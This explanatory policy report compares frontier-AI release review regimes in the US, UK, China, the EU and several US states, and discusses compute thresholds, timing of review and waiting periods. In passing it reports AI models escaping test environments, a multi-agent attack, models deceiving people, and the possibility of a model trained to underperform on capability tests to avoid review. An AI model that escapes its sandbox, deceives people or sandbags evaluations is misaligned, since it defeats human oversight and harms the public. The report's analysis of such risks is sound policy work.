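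At the end of September, the administration added another voluntary agreement. After a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation. Because the commitment is only morally binding, it gives officials no right to refuse a release, though they might cite it when asking for a delay.

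The Congressional Research Service mentions proposals in Congress for firmer rules. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers security testing of frontier models.

### British testing and the American request

The British government runs AISI, which was among the first state bodies to test frontier models. No British law requires developers to cooperate. A developer gives AISI access to a model, usually before release, and the institute's staff try to find dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. They can tell the developer what they found and publish a report, but they cannot delay the launch.

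This arrangement can still affect what a company does. A developer that learns of a serious weakness before launch has good reason to fix it, and may find the free expert help useful. AISI can also warn the public. In summer 2026 it published test results showing that leading models had deceived people and carried out attacks by themselves to a degree not seen before, according to 高. But the case of Fable 5 shows that AISI's testing has little formal force. AISI took part in the tests, but the decision that made the model unavailable for three weeks was made in Washington.

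In September the American government appeared to restrict AISI's access as well. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

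A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as standing policy for every new frontier model. If the policy already existed in June, it did not stop AISI from testing Fable 5 before launch, so it may only determine who tests a model first. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed them to Kelly by publication. Kelly also writes that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

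If the first reviewer uses up all the time before release, the British testers, who go second, would be examining a product that the British public could already use. Britain could give AISI its own legal claim to access by making that access a condition of offering a frontier model in the country. A developer facing demands from both governments might then launch later in Britain, and British hospitals and banks would wait longer for the same defensive tools.

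### China's assessment and filing system

China has gone furthest towards compulsory approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures do not apply to research or internal company use that offers no service to the public in mainland China.

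The provider tests the service itself or hires someone to do so, and sends the results to the regulator's office in its province. The application also includes the user agreement, the instructions given to people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check these documents and try out the service before passing the application to the national regulator. A successful service receives a filing number and a place on a public list. Someone who builds an app on a model that has already passed this process usually needs only a simpler local registration.

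On the scale of four strengths, filing is an approval requirement, although the word suggests mere notification. The regulator can send an application back or leave it unresolved, and companies normally wait for a filing number before they open a service to everyone. The regulator can also order a provider to correct a fault, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses.

A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks that the assessment examines, under five headings. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for a sensitive use such as medical advice. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach.

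The document sets pass marks for these risks. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless questions, a limit meant to discourage providers from making it refuse everything that sounds political. Examiners also check samples of the training data.

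A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass that part of the test. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults or unwelcome political remarks, where each answer does little harm. It would make little sense for instructions on building a biological weapon, because one accurate answer might be enough. The designer of an approval system could borrow the Chinese procedure but would need quite different tests for catastrophic risks.

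A state can run compulsory review on a large scale. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It handles this many partly by using provincial offices and partly by making companies assess themselves. The same method might let a Western regulator cope with many applications, although it would depend heavily on the companies' honesty. Officials could run more of the tests themselves for frontier models, because there are few of them.

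### European duties and the power to withdraw a model

The duties in the European Union's AI Act have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, help companies that build on the model to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. A compute threshold helps to identify them, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting it or of learning that it will. The provider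 must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The provider carries out these evaluations or arranges for them, and does not need anyone's agreement to release the model. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They do not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

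If the Commission is not satisfied, it can later demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's inner workings if necessary. If it finds a serious problem, it can request that the provider reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

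Europe can therefore block a model, although officials will mostly use this power after release. That may be soon enough for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it is too late for an open-weight one. The European procedure does have written grounds and fines that a court can review, unlike the process OpenAI faced in June 2026.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must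 report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The company decides whether the model is safe enough, and no official examines it before release. The law can punish the company for breaking its own framework or making a false statement about its risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold most of the technical knowledge. The law therefore leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some means of checking it. The law's effect depends heavily on how California carries it out, including how much detail it expects in the frameworks and how it sorts incident reports. The report describes the law as a first step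 and recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk themselves, and could have been sued if they judged it wrongly. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027 large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach and does not require approval.

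The resemblance suits OpenAI's strategy. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants several states to pass similar laws so that Congress can adopt the shared rules as a national standard, according to 高. OpenAI wants that standard to replace the state laws. Anthropic opposes replacing them unless Congress passes something at least as strong. A national law copied from these three would give the federal government more information about frontier models but no new power to stop one.

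### The procedures compared

| Procedure | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Compulsory? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Early access to models with strong hacking abilities | Federal agencies | No | Not under the order, though export controls and political pressure have done so |
| UK testing | Access to models, usually before release | AISI | No | No |
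| China's assessment and filing | Security assessment, test questions, keyword list and access to the service | Provincial and national internet regulators | Yes, for most public chatbots | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Notification, documentation and incident reports; a model report from companies that sign the code | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, apart from the code | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
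| California, New York and Illinois laws | Published safety information and incident reports | The public and state officials | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | No |

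## Choosing which models must be reviewed

Developers release thousands of AI models every year, and very few of them could help anyone cause a catastrophe, so a law on release review has to say which ones it covers. It needs to keep reviewers from spending their time on harmless models without letting a dangerous one be released unreviewed. Legislators can select models by training compute, measured capability or company size, or they can let an official choose. Most existing laws combine these methods.

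From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. These criteria make a definition easy to use, but it also has to cover the dangerous models, and the methods that do this best tend to be the hardest to use.

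### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the easiest measure to use because a developer has to plan a large training run well in advance. The usual estimate is:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters.

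Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly five times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and just under half of California's threshold of 10^26. European law would require the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law.

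The formula covers only the main training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to add most other computing that improves the model. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It need not count safety tests, which is sensible because more testing could otherwise push a model over the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent either way in the developer's estimate. The example model could therefore have used between 3.4 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same laws would apply throughout that range.

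Outsiders find compute harder to check because many companies keep the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) secret. The research group Epoch AI uses published details where it can and otherwise estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This undermines the use of compute as a stand-in for ability, because benchmark scores are already a measure of ability.

### The thresholds in force

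| Place | Compute line | Other conditions | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developers can contest their coverage, and the Commission can add models below the line | August 2025 |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue condition as California | January 2027 |
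| Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue condition as California | January 2027 |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |

The three American definitions are nearly identical. Like California's, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the South Korean threshold at at least 10^26 FLOP, while the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* puts it at more than 10^26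 and lists the other two conditions.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP missed most of the models that Europe's threshold of 10^25 covered. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but put the number above 10^26 in 2025 at only a few. The count of 33 is now out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months.

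Governments may not know how many models their rules cover. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the South Korean government believed no model anywhere met its criteria. That July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* said that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations of training compute. The difference may be due to South Korea's extra conditions or to companies' secrecy about how much compute they use.

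The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stayed fixed, an office that can examine five models a year thoroughly would have to hire many more people or do shallower reviews to cover 200.

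### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Raising the compute threshold as training runs grow keeps the number of reviews down, but it exempts more of the models that reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer who needs 10^26 FLOP to build a dangerous model this year would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, which is below California's threshold.

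DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a compute threshold can miss a highly capable model. Its open-weight model V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was comparable in mathematics and programming to OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available.

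Computing power used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total in Europe and in the three American states, but the total doesn't show what the developer was training the model to do. One developer might use 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to make a model more polite, and another might use the same amount to make a model better at breaking into computers.

Training compute does not include the computing done when a model is used. A user can do more with a model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try an attack a thousand times and keeping the attempt that works. Neither changes the weights, so the model's training compute stays the same. A reviewer who tests a model with a small budget may also underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from it.

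Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, leaves an even larger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes five trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 9 × 10^23. The Commission's guidelines count both amounts if the text is private, but not the computing used to train the larger model. The smaller model's total is therefore 4.9 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold, although it may have learned much of what the larger model can do.

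New York's legislature saw this problem. The RAISE Act as first passed also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Act's amended definitions do not mention distillation.

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold alone would reduce the number of models covered without identifying the dangerous ones more accurately.

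### Company size

Outsiders can check a company's accounts more easily than its training runs. A large company can also afford a review, and its models usually reach more people. California therefore imposes its heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model.

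New York first based this threshold on spending, setting it at $100 million of compute for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state later replaced this with California's revenue test. The change favours newcomers with rich investors. A start-up could raise $3 billion, train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and release it before earning any revenue, and it would avoid the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

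Anthropic's proposal would close part of that gap. The framework it published alongside Amodei's June essay (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer that builds models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would cover the start-up if the company put more than $1 billion of its money into that research in a year. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so the framework would also cover a large company that built the 400-billion-parameter model.

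Both conditions must hold, so a company with $300 million in AI revenue and $600 million in research spending would escape the framework whatever it built. California's legislature acknowledged a similar weakness in SB 53 when it wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the choices California makes as it puts the law into effect.

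A financial threshold works only while dangerous models are expensive to build. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to build them may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make more sense. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold selects models by the dangerous things they can do. If reviewers worry about hacking, they can require review of every model that completes a certain set of simulated attacks, regardless of who built it or how much it cost. The threshold would cover a distilled model with those skills but not a huge model that only forecasts the weather.

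If test scores decide which models must be reviewed, someone has to test each model to find out whether it needs a review. A developer can only guess the score before training, so it cannot plan confidently for a review. The score also depends on the tools and time that testers give the model. A developer that wants to avoid review has a reason to test its model badly, or even to train it to do poorly on the test. The Commission decided that it could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and used compute as an indicator.

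For systemic risk, European law sets a capability standard that covers models matching or exceeding the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard, but the developer can try to prove otherwise, for instance with benchmark scores. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards to do so, since those reduce a risk that the model still has. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

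This standard rises as the best models improve. A model that equals the best of 2026 might fall well behind by 2028, and its developer could then argue that it no longer belongs in the group, even if it could still help someone build a biological weapon. A fixed standard would keep covering such models, but the number of reviews would grow as more developers reached it. A fixed standard makes more sense for catastrophic dangers, because a pathogen is no less deadly when better models exist. A regulator could still retire part of the standard once defences improved, for example after software companies fixed the flaws that a certain class of model could find.

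A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested, then use the results to decide which need a full review. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP would notify the regulator and run a short set of standard tests, and only models with dangerous results would be fully reviewed. Developers would know before training that they had to run the tests, and most covered models would take little of the reviewers' time. The regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself to catch developers who had made only a weak attempt at them. Small, efficient models would still fall below the threshold, so the regulator would also need a way to add models that do not reach it.

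### Designation by an official

The European Commission already has such a power. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could cover a model like R1. But developers below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission, so it may first learn of a model when it is released, which is too late to stop an open-weight model from spreading.

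An official who chooses case by case can also favour one company over another. European law limits this with published criteria, and a developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

The American framework combines designation with a capability threshold, because the NSA's director applies a secret measure of hacking ability. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may learn its model's result without learning the threshold.

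Even a company that wants to cooperate cannot test its own model against a secret threshold, so it has to ask the government and may have to delay plans with customers until it gets an answer. A small developer with an unusually capable model may not realise that it should ask. If the director exempts one company's model but covers a competitor's similar model, neither the competitor nor the public can tell whether the measure justified the difference. The Federation of American Scientists adds that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the standard.

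These drawbacks are tolerable while participation is voluntary, but in a compulsory scheme a developer could break the law with no way of knowing it. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it measures, a compute level below which developers need not ask whether their model must be reviewed, and a deadline for answering those who ask. Attackers would learn little from this information, and most developers would know their legal position.

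### Open-weight and modified models

European law exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The three state laws have no exemption for open weights. Their definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Only the American voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

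Open-weight models should arguably be reviewed at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because the developer cannot withdraw them and other people can improve them for years with methods that did not exist at release. A reviewer therefore has to consider what a model might be able to do after such improvements, as well as what it can do at release. A lower threshold would subject more universities and small companies to review, including many whose models never cause any harm. Applying it only to abilities relevant to biological weapons and hacking would keep that number down.

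Someone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In Europe, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning needs. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Freshfields explain. Someone who modified the 400-billion-parameter model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have a developer's duties only if the original company had kept its compute secret.

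According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tuned versions of large models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside that definition.

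Compute is a poor test for modified models, because removing a model's safeguards or training it on a specialised collection of laboratory methods takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. A rule could instead cover any modification that removes safeguards or adds a listed dangerous skill. This would work for companies that sell modified models, but not for people who post them online anonymously. The review of the original model is the only dependable chance to address the risk from anonymous modifications, so reviewers would have to test an open-weight model as if someone had already removed its safeguards.

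### Groups of agents

All of these laws apply to individual models, but a group of agents may manage an attack that a single agent would not, because agents can divide up a task, share what they find and carry on when one of them fails. About 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange before the Hugging Face attack.

Adding up training compute would not measure the extra ability of a group of models, which comes from computing at the time of use. A thousand copies of one model require no more training than a single copy. Under the European guidelines, a developer that merges several models' weights into one model must count the training compute of all of them. This rule does not cover agents that only exchange messages, because their weights stay separate. Ten different models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would all stay below the European threshold, even if they worked together.

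A capability threshold can cover groups of models if the reviewer tests models in groups. The reviewer could run a model in groups of the size that its developer plans to use or sell, with the same tools. That would not help when a customer combines models from several developers, each of which passed its own review. Only the customer can test the whole group, so the law would have to require whoever runs the group to test it.

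## Choosing when the review takes place and how long it lasts

Reviewers can learn more about a model the longer they wait, but they can prevent less harm. Before training, there is no model to test. By general release, reviewers may have months of test results, but someone may already have stolen the weights, or the developer may have used the model to build the next one. A law can require a review before training, before internal deployment, before a staged release to chosen partners, before general release, after each major update, or at several of these points.

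### Before training

A reviewer who examines a training run before it starts has only the developer's plans, its record with earlier models and forecasts from smaller runs. The reviewer cannot tell from these whether the finished model will help someone make a biological weapon, but can judge whether the developer is prepared to handle a model that would, for instance whether it could protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service and has an isolated place to run dangerous tests. Security is the best reason to check this early, because thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist.

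Refusing approval before training is blunt because it blocks every use of the model based on a forecast, so it makes sense to check only security and testing plans at this stage and judge the model's abilities later. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so a law could also require them to test a copy at set intervals and stop training if the results were alarming.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei (2026) goes further. He proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public were unacceptable, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

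### The gap before release

Once training ends, testers can directly measure how well a model hacks and check whether it cheats at its tasks. The safeguards meant for customers may still be unfinished, but company staff often don't need them and can start using the model immediately.

A rule tied to public release does not cover this period. During it, someone can steal the model, or the model can act outside its test environment, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped internal tests that summer.

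The model can also help build its successor. If staff use an unreviewed model to write training code or select training data, a flaw in it may carry over into the next model, and the company may depend on both before a reviewer sees either. A company might even keep its best model unreleased because it is worth more as a research tool than as a product, in which case a release rule would never apply to it.

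A check before internal deployment would close most of this gap, although it could not undo a theft during training. Such a check is harder to define than one at release, because testing a model means running it, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test. The rule would have to allow tests in an isolated environment while restricting other uses until the model passed. Enforcing it would also depend on someone inside the company noticing violations, since there is no public launch.

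### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a narrower restriction on internal use because he is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He accepts that companies have done some of this for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. He wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks they cannot do this yet but may soon be able to.

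Amodei's proposed law would set an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make later models more capable. He compares this to "a control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day version that applies after it trains any model that advances the frontier. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors to keep pace with competitors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

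The restriction covers only research on capabilities, so staff can still use the model for other work during the 14 days, and the wait does little to protect against theft or an escape. It can also be hard to tell what a piece of work is for, because an engineer who uses the model to fix a training program may help both safety research and the next frontier model. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check what staff do. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" for work of this kind.

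The wait slows research less than one might expect, because staff keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two".

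Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and uses the same group's modelling, so the two analyses are not independent evidence. He projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. He generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Under a law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

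In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a system nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them. He acknowledges that Amodei proposes that the law require longer waits, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt them without a guarantee that its competitors will too. He wants Anthropic to stop building such systems whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

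Waiting also allows time to test a model before it affects its successor, a benefit the forecasts leave out. Fourteen days may be enough to find an obvious fault. Without the wait, staff could build on a model with that fault from the first day.

### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic also held models back at three points in autumn 2026, and some press accounts treated them as one. Johnson described a six-week delay to a model's public release and its use by employees, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns from text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported it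 this way.

The pause in releases was also real, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it was a separate decision made for a different reason.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | Better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
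| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |

Amodei writes that no safety or security incident caused the six-week training delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both may be right, since a company can lose much of its commercial lead while the field hardly slows.

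Research also continued in the meantime. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that smaller experiments will let Anthropic make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety and security.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders have little way of telling. If developers had to register a planned start date with a regulator, the regulator could at least check whether a later date was a real delay.

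Amodei also wants the government to be able to impose pauses. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for research, because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. Johnson reports that Amodei would let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), decide when a pause is necessary.

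### Releasing a model in steps

Reviewers can test the finished model together with its safeguards before a staged release, when a refusal still keeps the model away from every outsider. If they approve the model, the partners who receive it first can discover faults that laboratory tests missed, because they use it on real systems and for their own purposes. A second check can take the partners' experience into account before general release makes the model available to millions of customers, including criminals and careless users.

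Executive Order 14409 places the government's review before partners get access to a model. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, has no separate review between that access and general release. Officials still insisted on something similar for GPT-5.6, when they approved its general release after a preview for partners.

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the review before general release need not be final. If reviewers miss a dangerous ability, the developer can tighten the safeguards the next day or withdraw the model. A regulator might reasonably approve such a model despite some doubts, provided that the developer watches for misuse and reports what it finds.

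An open-weight model needs the strictest check at the last step because nobody can correct a mistaken approval. Better misuse classifiers would not help, because they work only on requests that pass through the developer's own systems. A reviewer should therefore approve an open-weight model only if it would be acceptable with no safeguards.

A developer could gather more evidence by selling access through its own servers for a few months before publishing a model's weights. Reviewers could see what people tried to do with the model. They would learn less about what it could do for those people, because the safeguards would block some of the attempts. Researchers who needed the weights would have to wait.

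### After each major update

A developer can change a model a great deal after its review. More training may improve the model's hacking ability, and new software tools may let it act for longer without supervision. The developer may also loosen a safeguard after customers complain that the model refuses too much. Reviewers who examine the model after release can use records of real misuse, which are better evidence than any laboratory simulation, but they can only prevent further harm.

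Frequent updates would soon overwhelm a slow reviewer. Rojas lists three Anthropic launches: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If a 90-day rule had covered all of them and the company had kept the same launch dates, reviewers would have had to work on all three launches at once for about six weeks.

The regulator could instead repeat a short set of tests after each update and order a full review only when a score rose sharply or the developer removed an important safeguard. This would avoid delaying small corrections, including security fixes. The regulator would also need to limit how much a model could change in total between full reviews, because several small updates can amount to a new model.

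### The dispute over 14, 30 and 90 days

A May 2026 draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed agencies up to 90 days to review a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. President Trump refused to sign the draft on 21 May, and the text he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for a fast-moving industry. But Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary scheme, while Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against the order. Sean Cooksey of BGR called the shorter period a minor win for the industry, since the rest of the order had hardly changed.

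When the review period ends matters as well as how long it lasts. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes the draft order's 90 days as running up to public release. The signed order's 30 days end earlier, when trusted partners receive the model. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government five days and still be within the order.

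### What testers can do in the time

In 14 days, testers can run large automated tests, in which a model attempts hundreds of problems and a computer scores its answers. They can also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and spend a few days attacking the safeguards. The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, but OpenAI had already done much of the testing.

Two weeks leave little time to follow up on a strange result. When three outside researchers had six days to study the Hugging Face attack, they needed an AI model to help them read the records. With 30 days, testers can investigate why a model behaved oddly and try it with different tools, or ask a second team to repeat an important test.

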